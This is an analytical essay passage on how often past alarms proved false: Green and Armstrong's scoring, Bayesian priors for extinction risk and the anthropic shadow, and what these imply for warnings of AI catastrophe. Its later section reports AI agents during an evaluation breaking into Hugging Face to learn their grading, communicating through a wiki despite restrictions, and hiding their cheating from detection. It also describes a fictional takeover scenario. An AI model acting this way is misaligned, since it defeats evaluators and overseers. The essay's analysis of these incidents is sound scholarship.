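In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2013) liked the general approach but found the execution "disturbingly flawed". He checked the two cases he knew something about. Green and Armstrong had scored each forecast +1 if it was accurate, 0 if the effect was minor or absent, and −1 if the effect went in the wrong direction. They gave −1 to the warning that radon, a radioactive gas, causes lung cancer when it collects in houses, which taken literally means that radon at home saves lives. Gelman had worked on household radon in the 1990s and understood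 that it causes several thousand extra cancers a year in the United States. They also gave −1 to the fear that power lines cause cancer, which should have scored 0 because the evidence was that power lines have no effect. One of Gelman's readers noticed that none of the 26 alarms had scored +1.

Several alarms appear both here and among the 88, and the verdicts differ sharply.

| Alarm | Green and Armstrong | Hansen and Tickner |
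|---|---|---|
| CFCs and the ozone layer | Wrong | Real risk |
| Radon in homes | Wrong | Real risk |
| Second-hand smoke and lung cancer | Wrong | Real risk |
| Acid rain | Wrong | Real risk |
| Mercury in fish | Wrong | Real risk |
| Mad cow disease | Wrong | Jury still out |
| Fluoride in drinking water | Wrong | No regulation |

On acid rain, Green and Armstrong emphasise how little damage an American research programme found, while Hansen and Tickner emphasise the forests that the same programme found damaged.

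Some of Green and Armstrong's verdicts are mistaken. They dismiss the warning about CFCs partly because the sea releases 400 times as much chlorine as CFC production did at its peak. But rain washes most of the sea's chlorine out of the air before it can reach the ozone layer, while CFCs carry their chlorine up to it. They also write that there is no scientific evidence that lead from car exhausts did harm in practice, although many studies have linked it to lower intelligence in children.

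They also define false alarms unusually broadly. Green wrote in The Gazette, an Iowa newspaper, that each alarm was false "either completely" or to such an extent that the remedies did much more harm than the problem. An accurate warning followed by a bad policy could therefore count as false. Governments acted on 23 of the 26 alarms, and any harm they prevented would look like a failed forecast.

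Green and Armstrong also had a strong view about climate change before they began. In *Research on Forecasting for the Manmade Global Warming Alarm*, Armstrong, Green and Soon (2011) told a committee of the US Congress that the alarm came from "an anti-scientific political movement", and that they had turned to the analogies after reaching this conclusion. Green and Armstrong scored the cases themselves. They called the results preliminary and invited others to submit ratings, but three years later they reported the same 26 cases and the same totals. By then they were forecasting that the average global temperature would stay within half a degree of its 2013 level for the rest of the century.

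In 2007 Armstrong challenged Al Gore, the former US vice president, to bet on whether temperatures would rise over the next ten years. Gore declined, but Armstrong kept score anyway. In *A Friendly Bet on Global Warming*, he reported that his forecast had been closer in 40 of the first 60 months. RealClimate (2021), a blog by climate scientists, objected that he had assigned Gore a forecast of 0.3 °C of warming per decade, when the main international forecasts of the time were much closer to 0.2 °C. The higher figure made Gore's side of the bet easier to beat.

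Green and Armstrong were already convinced that the case they wanted to predict was a false alarm when they decided which alarms were similar enough to include and scored them. People with strong opinions can still count correctly, so this doesn't prove that the analogies are worthless. But the result of 26 out of 26 includes the ozone layer, which makes it better evidence about the scoring than about alarms.

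### A probability from no extinctions

Some warnings predict human extinction, which has never happened, so nobody can calculate a frequency in the usual way. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff looked for a starting estimate of the chance that superhuman AI would wipe out humanity. One of his methods was to pick out, from a timeline of historic inventions, those that a reasonable person might have feared would cause something like extinction, and none of them did.

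To turn this into a probability he needed a prior, a description of what someone believes about the chance before seeing the record. He chose one called Beta(0.5, 0.5), which covers every chance from 0 to 1, gives extra weight to the two ends, and has an average of one half. The average of any Beta(*a*, *b*) is *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*). Each threatening invention that does not cause extinction adds 1 to *b*, so after *n* of them the expected chance for the next one is:

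0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 + *n*) = 1 ÷ (2*n* + 2)

Freitas-Groff counted the inventions in several ways. His results for the first 50 years after an invention correspond to about seven inventions on one definition and 81 on another:

*n* = 7: 1 ÷ 16 ≈ 6 per cent

*n* = 81: 1 ÷ 164 ≈ 0.6 per cent

The larger count includes many similar inventions. When he grouped them into categories, he got 5 per cent, which corresponds to nine. The history is the same either way, and someone who counted every model of bomb separately could make the next invention look even safer without learning anything new about it.

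The prior matters at least as much. Because the record contains no extinctions, the 0.5 in the numerator comes entirely from the prior, and the evidence affects only the denominator. The table shows the expected chance under different priors.

| Prior | Average before any evidence | After 7 inventions | After 81 inventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 11% | 1.2% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 6% | 0.6% |
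| Beta(0.1, 0.9) | 10% | 1.3% | 0.12% |
| Beta(0.01, 0.99) | 1% | 0.13% | 0.012% |

The highest figure is about 900 times the lowest. Even the first two rows differ by a factor of two, although both start from an average of 50 per cent.

Freitas-Groff also calculated a risk bound that needs no prior. He asked how high the chance per invention could be before a record with no extinctions became a 1-in-100 fluke:

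1 − 0.01^(1/*n*)

This is about 48 per cent for seven inventions and about 5.5 per cent for 81, so a short record of survival rules out very little.

He acknowledges these weaknesses. He calls his choice of inventions subjective, suggests that the figures from the prior should perhaps be treated as upper limits, and gives the method much less weight than other comparisons in the document. The calculation is most useful for showing that "it has never happened before" doesn't by itself justify a figure as low as one in a million. With this prior, a figure that low would require about half a million harmless inventions.

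The same arithmetic shows how fragile Green and Armstrong's result is. If *k* out of *n* past alarms were right, the expected chance that the next one is right is (*k* + 0.5) ÷ (*n* + 1). With none right out of 26, that is about 2 per cent. If the five alarms that Hansen and Tickner call real risks in the table above were right, it becomes:

5.5 ÷ 27 ≈ 20 per cent

### Counting catastrophes

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, counted catastrophes instead of alarms, so he did not have to judge the alarms. He combined lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, and found 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1 per cent of the world's population within a decade, or about one every 50 years. In his data, events ten times as deadly were about a tenth as common.

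These figures give a way to check how bold a forecast was. Ehrlich treated it as certain that a catastrophe would kill at least 200 million people in a decade, about 5 per cent of those then alive. On Steinhardt's pattern, a catastrophe of that size from any cause has a chance of roughly 0.4 per cent a year, or 4 per cent in a decade.

A vague forecast, on the other hand, can succeed by luck. Someone who predicts that something or other will kill 1 per cent of humanity within ten years has a fair chance of being right:

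1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18 per cent

Every event that met Steinhardt's 1 per cent threshold was a war, famine or epidemic. That is a reason to take a warning of famine more seriously at first than a warning of a kind of disaster that has never happened, though it doesn't show that either warning is right.

In Steinhardt's list, catastrophes seem to become more common in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, which he thinks is probably because people kept better records. The list also counts the Taiping Rebellion in China twice, once as a war and once as a famine. The world has been unusually calm since about 1960, so the long-run rate may be too high for the present, unless the calm is temporary.

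Even a perfect count of catastrophes would not show how often alarms are false. In the earlier tornado example, such a count would give the number of storms that produced a tornado but not the number of warnings. If people had issued 20 warnings of catastrophes on this scale since 1500, half could have been right, but if they had issued 20,000, almost all would have been wrong.

### The missing denominator

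Nobody knows how many alarms there have been. People forget most of them, and may not forget true and false ones at the same rate.

Uneven recording can badly distort the share of alarms that seem to have been right. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 alarms were right, or 10 per cent. If historians record half of the correct alarms but only a tenth of the false ones, their list will contain 50 correct alarms and 90 false ones, so 36 per cent will seem to have been right. If they instead record a tenth of the correct alarms and half of the false ones, the list will contain 10 correct alarms and 450 false ones, so only 2 per cent will. Nobody could work out the true share from either list alone.

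It is also unclear what counts as one alarm. Green and Armstrong list three alarms about population and famine: Malthus in 1798, Ehrlich in 1968, and a computer model sponsored by the Club of Rome in 1972. Someone else might count these as one idea that failed three times, or as hundreds of alarms by different authors. Warnings that people acted on can also be hard to classify, as the dispute over the Y2K bug shows, and a count might include dozens of them.

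None of these attempts counts outsiders' alarms separately. Hansen and colleagues started from disputed regulations, many of which began with research in the responsible field. Green and Armstrong required experts to have endorsed the alarm, which would exclude Browning's earthquake and Wagner's campaign against colliders. Their 26 alarms include only one of the seven episodes examined in earlier sections, Ehrlich's famines. Freitas-Groff counted inventions and Steinhardt counted disasters, regardless of who, if anyone, had predicted them. So even if one of their figures were reliable, it would not measure how often an outsider's alarm is false.

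### When nobody would be left to count

Extinction would leave no one to record that a warning had been right. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom call the resulting gap in the record the anthropic shadow. Imagine 1,000 inhabited planets, each with a 50 per cent chance of a disaster that kills everyone nine times out of ten. The disaster strikes 500 planets and leaves survivors on 50 of them. The other 500 planets also still have people, so the share of inhabited planets with such a disaster in their past is:

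50 ÷ (500 + 50) ≈ 9 per cent

If people on these planets pooled their histories, they would put the chance of the disaster at 9 per cent, although the true chance was 50 per cent. If the disaster always killed everyone, they would put the chance at zero.

*Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a blog post, applies this to prophets of doom and argues that their failures should not reassure anyone. In reply, a reader described people who each toss a biased coin many times and will probably paint a blue tile red if it comes up heads. Those whose tiles are still blue will on average have had fewer heads than the coin's bias would suggest. But they should still estimate the bias by counting the heads they saw, because the coin affects the tile only through the tosses. Similarly, once people know whether a disaster happened, their own existence is no further evidence of how likely it was.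 Thomas also denies that the shadow biases estimates.

The author of the post answered that a person can see a red tile, but nobody can observe their own extinction. The disagreement is about whether survival counts as ordinary evidence. Suppose a disaster that would kill everyone had a chance of either 1 per cent or 50 per cent. If survival is ordinary evidence, it favours the lower figure with a likelihood ratio of about 2:

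0.99 ÷ 0.5 ≈ 2

Survival is either evidence that the danger was low or, if the likelihood ratio is 1, no evidence either way. The anthropic shadow can therefore weaken a reassuring record, but it can't turn a failed prophecy into evidence for the next one.

The dispute matters for warnings that everyone would die, such as those about vacuum decay and a burning atmosphere, and for Freitas-Groff's calculation. He thinks that most man-made dangers are too recent for the effect to be large. That is reasonable if the danger from each invention is small, but the calculation is meant to find out how large that danger is. Even for extinction, some evidence does not depend on the observers' survival, such as the other planets that Tegmark and Bostrom used. Near misses can also provide evidence, and another reader of the blog post pointed out that scientists know of few, if any, occasions when an asteroid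 or a supervolcano almost wiped out humanity.

The anthropic shadow doesn't affect most alarms, so it can't be used to defend them when their predictions fail. The 88 cases and the 26 analogies concern such things as pesticides, vaccines and food, and people would have survived to record the damage if the warnings had been right.

### What a sound count would need

To measure how often alarms prove false, a researcher would have to choose the alarms without knowing how they turned out. The best source would be a record kept at the time, such as every warning sent to a particular agency or printed in certain newspapers over several decades. The researcher would set the rules in advance, including how large the predicted harm must be and when repeated warnings count as one. To learn about outsiders, the researcher would also need to record what each person who gave a warning knew and which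 field, if any, was responsible for the question.

Several people with different views should then judge the outcomes separately and publish their disagreements. They would need more than two labels, because an alarm can be overblown without being unfounded, and some alarms will remain unresolved. They should also record the odds given with each alarm. Finally, they would have to look for disasters that nobody warned about, or they would learn nothing about false negatives.

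Something close to the right kind of record exists for earthquakes. The council that reviewed Browning's prediction had received about 300 others since 1977, and had not selected them by how they turned out. A researcher could compare them all with the earthquake catalogue, allowing for lucky hits as the panel did with Browning's dates. If 1 per cent of such predictions were sound, the chance of finding none among 300 would be only about 5 per cent:

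0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If none of them did better than chance, that would be good evidence that fewer than one earthquake prediction in a hundred deserves to be believed.

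## What the record implies for warnings of AI catastrophe

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, one of the companies building the most advanced AI, and accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve the problem.

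Some sceptics answered by pointing to old alarms. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist Mueller (2026) compared the AI warnings to a British leader's claim after the First World War that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. He also recalled that the prominent international relations scholar Hans Morgenthau declared in 1979 that nothing could prevent a nuclear war.

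### A steady demand for doom

Ben Landau-Taylor, who studies society and industry, had made a more careful version of this argument in April 2026. In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, published in Palladium, he traces popular fears that technology will destroy civilisation to the end of the First World War and finds almost none before then. Some nineteenth-century intellectuals worried that industry would collapse when coal ran out, but the public barely noticed.

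Since then people have feared bombing from the air, nuclear explosions, worldwide fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution, global warming and now AI. Landau-Taylor concludes that the demand for such stories is much greater than the supply of actual catastrophes.

He thinks these fears spread in much the same way each time. Intellectuals first describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, and they are usually right about that. Some of them then give a vivid account of how it could happen within a decade or two. These accounts rely on much shakier assumptions, and the careful writers say so, which means nobody can prove them wrong later. Campaigners, journalists and novelists repeat the story without the caveats. The public waits 20 or 30 years and then loses interest, often without anyone having refuted the original argument.

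In his view, the mistake is to jump from "possible" to "soon". Writers have imagined robot uprisings since 1920, so he thinks people who warn of one today mainly add intellectual authority to the claim that it is close. He considers their forecasts and graphs little more than a shared feeling expressed in numbers.

Landau-Taylor accepts that technology's destructive power grows over time, and he does not conclude that AI is safe. He asks readers to judge each warning on its technical merits and to insist on an argument that covers every step.

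His history is a good reason to ignore how popular an alarm is. If the public will believe in some technological doom in almost any decade, its belief in AI doom is hardly evidence about AI. But that readiness to believe would also help a true warning spread, so it isn't evidence that AI is safe either.

His list also mixes different outcomes. Some of the fears were overblown, but part of the danger from pollution shrank because people acted on warnings. Rich countries made factories clean up in the 1970s, and manufacturers replaced CFCs. The claim that a large nuclear war would end civilisation has never been tested.

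An excellent record does not guarantee that a person's next alarm will be sound. One item on the list involves Leo Szilard, who had earlier foreseen the nuclear chain reaction. In 1950 he popularised the idea of a "cobalt bomb" that would spread long-lasting radiation. People came to fear that a war would make the whole Earth uninhabitable, which Landau-Taylor considers practically impossible because weather spreads fallout too unevenly.

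### Coffee and other chosen examples

A cruder version of the argument holds that the fear of AI will look silly one day because the fear of coffee does now. That single example shows only that alarms can fail, and people also worried too little about tobacco and leaded petrol, which did enormous harm. To strengthen the argument, a sceptic would have to show that needless fears are more common than neglected dangers, and nobody has a sound count of either.

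People who worry about AI sometimes make the same mistake. They often point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms shortly before Szilard thought of the chain reaction, but this shows only that an expert can be wrong.

Others defend past alarmists by arguing that they were often right about what would change. Coffee houses did help revolutionaries to organise, and machines did put textile workers out of work. Critics answer that these examples are selective too, since people also warned, wrongly, that Dungeons & Dragons would turn children to Satanism. Besides, a correct warning that an invention will eliminate some jobs gives little reason to believe a warning that everyone will die, because the two claims are so different.

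The writer Scott Alexander gives a better reason not to dismiss repeated warnings in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*. In his example, a doctor warns a patient that 100 milligrams of an experimental drug might be unsafe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same happens at 250 and 500 milligrams. The patient then stops listening, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies. Each warning was sensible, because the doctor had said only that the next dose might be dangerous.

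The example assumes that a dangerous dose exists. If the drug were harmless, the doctor would have sounded just as prudent, so each safe dose should count at least slightly against the warning. How much it counts depends on how definite the warning was. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a disaster will strike in the next 30 years, with every year equally likely, and that otherwise it will never happen. After 20 quiet years, the chance that it is still to come is:

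(0.5 × 10/30) ÷ (0.5 × 10/30 + 0.5) = 0.25

The public is fairly reasonable to lose interest in a dated prediction after 20 or 30 years. For AI, though, the number of years matters less than how capable the systems have become. The absence of a catastrophe before powerful AI existed is very weak evidence about how dangerous powerful AI would be.

### No reference class

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think neither side can get a useful probability from history. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they explain that a forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar events, as car insurers do, or by calculating it from a reliable theory. Both methods work for asteroid impacts, because scientists have recorded thousands of small ones and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate to large ones. Forecasters can't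 use either method for extinction caused by AI. Past animal extinctions and industrial accidents don't show whether anyone will build superintelligent AI, meaning AI much smarter than any human, or lose control of it.

That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In a tournament in late 2022, AI experts and people with a strong record in forecasting spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median forecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the forecasters said practically zero.

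A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't settle whether to believe their warnings of catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. With a common scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the second is worse. Someone who greatly exaggerates the probability of rare disasters can therefore keep an excellent record for a whole career.

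If AI has no reference class, nobody can derive Hubinger's 10 per cent from past events or take reassurance from Ehrlich's failed predictions of famine. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander criticises the argument that AI will be fine because its future is completely uncertain.

Narayanan and Kapoor do favour one side on policy. They think people who want governments to restrict AI must justify their probabilities, because restrictions limit freedom. They also think restricting development would probably increase the risk. A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would make it worse. This seems right, but it does not undermine the argument about the burden of proof, because that argument concerns what a government may do without good evidence, and people can accept it whatever they think the risk is.

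### Whether the warners are still outsiders

Most of the people who first warned of AI catastrophe were outsiders or worked where no field existed. Landau-Taylor recounts in Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025) that the fear began in debates among academics and people on the internet, and that scientists such as Stephen Hawking and Geoffrey Hinton endorsed it later. Hawking was a physicist with no special standing in AI, but Hinton helped invent the methods behind modern systems.

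So did Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's top prize, with Hinton. According to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he wants safeguards for AI like those for nuclear weapons. In an open letter to fellow researchers that October, Bengio (2026) admitted that he had long played down his colleagues' warnings because he needed to believe that his life's work was harmless, and that ChatGPT changed his mind. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, warns that humanity may not survive the arrival of AI agents smarter than any person.

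Many less famous researchers share some of this concern. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 AI researchers answered a 2023 survey question about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanently take away people's power over their future. The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust surveys like this, partly because worried researchers may be more likely to reply. Results also depend on who is asked. Before a Harvard event on the subject, the audience gave a mean of 50.5 per cent on a similar question.

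Whether AI could kill everyone is a hybridized question in Ballantyne's sense, and these researchers are insiders on only part of it. They can judge how AI systems behave and how quickly they are improving, but the answer also depends on biology, war and politics. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, finds little reason to think that people at AI companies have broad expertise in how the world works. Programmers who warned that Y2K would bring collapse were also insiders on only part of their question.

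The science writer Ball (2026) argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that working in the industry makes people *less* reliable commentators. He believes Coxon and Hubinger are sincere, but points out that Coxon's explanation on television needed no inside knowledge and that Hubinger's figure seems to have no basis. Narayanan and Kapoor describe one likely bias: people who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and their colleagues then reinforce the belief.

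This is a fair reason to discount insiders' probabilities, but insiders who dismiss the danger can be biased too. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the best-known book predicting extinction offers no real evidence for it, but they were responding to critics who said their work would destroy the world.

Sceptics can therefore no longer dismiss the alarm as the work of outsiders. But support from insiders does not show that it is true, since good chemists wrongly believed in polywater.

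### How the AI warnings compare with past alarms

The warnings about AI resemble several false alarms in that the warners do not agree on a mechanism or a date. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, reports that in November the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected an AI as capable as a researcher at a leading company to appear in 2027. Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, gave a chance of perhaps 20 per cent that misaligned AI would make normal life impossible within a year, through death, enslavement or side effects such as war. Hubinger's 10 per cent covers only human extinction, over ten years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose work inspired much of the movement, deliberately gives no dates.

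The scenarios can also be vivid. In one from the AI Futures Project, an AI secretly infects almost everyone with biological weapons, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors. Such detail makes a story more memorable but less probable, because each added detail also has to come true. Scenarios are often mistaken for firm predictions, too. Many readers took the title of the group's *AI 2027* as one, although 2027 was only the single most likely year and the forecasters' median dates ranged from 2028 to 2032.

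Mueller adds that a forecast of 10 per cent can hardly fail, since the forecasters can say after ten quiet years that they always thought survival nine times as likely. Survival would indeed favour someone who had said 0.1 per cent only slightly:

0.999 ÷ 0.9 = 1.11

But this is true of any forecast that gives a disaster a low probability, including a correct one. The warners' shorter-term predictions are a better test, and so far the claim that powerful AI would come soon has done better than Ehrlich's claim about famine. Soon after the release of GPT-4, Alexander pointed out that AI had moved faster than most people expected. Kapoor and Narayanan, who are much more sceptical, now say they underestimated how quickly it could improve in areas such as cybersecurity. This evidence supports the claim that powerful AI will come soon, but the claim that extinction will come soon needs a separate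 argument.

Warnings about AI also differ from most of the false alarms in two important ways. The first is that they can't be checked against a natural precedent. Bethe could point to the stars and the Brookhaven physicists to cosmic rays, but nobody knows of a planet where machines more capable than people have operated harmlessly for millions of years. The lack of a precedent removes a common reason for reassurance, but it doesn't show that AI is dangerous.

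The other difference is that AI systems exist and people can test them, whereas nobody could test grey goo. By September 2026 several tests had gone badly wrong. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) gained internet access during an evaluation. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Agents also used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions. *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* reports that agents tried to avoid detection and altered their answers to hide their cheating.

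Sceptics such as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball cites, blame poor security. She says OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left a route to the internet, and that its staff could have switched the system off at any time. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that known methods would have prevented the break-in. They also find it reassuring that the misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done, because this gives people time to respond.

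That reassurance may be weaker than it looks, because people know only about the agents they caught. Any that concealed their behaviour well would be missing from the evidence, so the known cases will tend to look incompetent. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

Still, these failures do not establish that AI will cause extinction. An agent that breaks rules to get a better grade shows that current training can produce systems that ignore instructions, as people warning about AI had long predicted. To cause extinction, future systems would also have to pursue goals that lead them to kill people, defeat every attempt to stop them and reach people everywhere on Earth. The incidents are some evidence that systems could pursue such goals, but very little evidence that they could reach everyone. Marcus has never seen anyone in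 the movement explain convincingly how AI would get from seeking power to killing everyone.

AI incidents should change people's minds only as much as they surprise them. The philosopher Carlsmith argues that anyone who can predict that future AI will frighten them more should already be that worried. The Hugging Face break-in gave little new information to people who had long expected AI systems to cheat and escape, but a lot to those who had called such behaviour science fiction.

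### A worked example

Bayes' rule can combine a base rate with these features. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. The claim is that AI will kill nearly everyone, or permanently take control of the future from people, unless people change course. Suppose that 1 in 100 warnings of this kind is right, or odds of 1 to 99. Each feature multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio.

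| Feature of the AI warnings | Sceptical ratio | Worried ratio |
|---|---|---|
| No harmless natural precedent | 1.5 | 3 |
| Specialists have joined the warners | 1 | 2 |
| Evidence has grown | 1.5 | 4 |
| No worked-out path to extinction | 0.3 | 1 |
| All four multiplied | 0.675 | 24 |

The ten cases compared earlier suggest a ratio of 3.5 for the first feature, because all three true warnings and two of the seven others lacked a harmless natural precedent. Ten cases is a very small sample, so both readers use a lower figure. The sceptic gives the specialists' support a ratio of 1 because people who fear AI may choose to work on it. The sceptic also thinks careless companies would have had similar incidents even if AI were easy to control. The worried reader does not expect anyone to foresee exactly how a much more intelligent opponent would win, so the missing path to extinction does not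 change that reader's estimate.

For the worried reader, the calculation is:

1/99 × 24 ≈ 0.24

0.24 ÷ (1 + 0.24) ≈ 20 per cent

The sceptic gets 0.7 per cent from the same base rate. But neither has a good reason to start from exactly 1 per cent. Freitas-Groff's count of past inventions alone gave starting figures from 0.6 to 6 per cent, depending on what he included. The next table shows the results for other base rates.

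| Base rate | Sceptical answer | Worried answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.07% | 2.3% |
| 1% | 0.7% | 20% |
| 10% | 7% | 73% |

The answers range from less than one in a thousand to nearly three in four, so the method cannot settle the argument, but it does show where people disagree. A sceptic who starts at 0.1 per cent and accepts all of the worried reader's ratios still ends up at only 2.3 per cent. To persuade this sceptic, the worried reader would have to defend a higher base rate or produce much stronger evidence than any so far.

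Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the features are independent, which they probably aren't. Specialists such as Bengio joined the warners partly because the evidence had grown, so the worried reader may be counting the same evidence twice. With a base rate of 1 per cent, leaving out the row about specialists reduces that reader's answer from 20 to 11 per cent.

### From belief to action

A person can doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe and still support precautions. Suppose a measure would remove a tenth of the risk, and would cost as much as the loss of a million lives, for instance by delaying new medicines. With eight billion people at stake, it is worth taking if the chance of extinction is above:

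1,000,000 ÷ (0.1 × 8,000,000,000) = 0.00125, or 1 in 800

A sceptic who starts from a base rate of 1 per cent and ends at 0.7 per cent should support this measure, even while thinking that the warning is almost certainly false, but one who ends at 0.07 per cent should not.

But the same reasoning would justify acting on many false alarms. If a hundred warnings each had a 1 in 800 chance of being right, and responding to each took 1 per cent of the world's income, responding to them all would take everything people earn. Some people also count everyone who might ever be born, which makes the loss so large that almost any probability justifies almost any cost. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs anything they might give up for it. Kent's strictest limit for colliders, which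 counted future generations, led towards the same conclusion.

The calculation also assumes that the measure works. The figure of a tenth is as uncertain as the probability of extinction, and some measures could increase the risk. A pause in one country might let less careful developers elsewhere take the lead. Anyone proposing an expensive measure should therefore have evidence about the measure as well as the danger.

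False alarms can do other harm. Ball cites Jack Stilgoe, an expert on science policy, who worries that talk of extinction obscures present harms such as fraud and deepfakes. Drexler made a similar complaint about grey goo. Marcus thinks the warnings have made AI companies richer by convincing investors that the technology is immensely powerful. The forced sterilisations in India show what governments may do when people believe that a catastrophe is certain. Warners might avoid contributing to such harm by giving a probability instead of claiming certainty.

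Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk of extinction were negligible. In 2026 they proposed making AI companies liable for what their agents do, and investing in defences against specific dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. These measures would have been useful in the Hugging Face case.

The reader who said that uncertainty cuts both ways asked why governments should not also choose policies that would help if the risk were high. If it is high, modest rules might do very little. Benton argues that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety, because the losses from falling behind are too great. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had all mentioned a risk of roughly 10 to 25 per cent while continuing to build more powerful systems. Someone who believes those figures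 has good reason to think that voluntary restraint won't be enough, and to want an international agreement to slow or stop development.

Sceptics and worried readers will probably keep disagreeing about a halt, but they can agree on measures that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as independent tests of new systems and public reports of incidents. These would also produce evidence about which side is right. A government can require tests of AI without endorsing anyone's estimate of the chance of extinction, just as Memphis State promoted earthquake preparedness without endorsing Browning's date.
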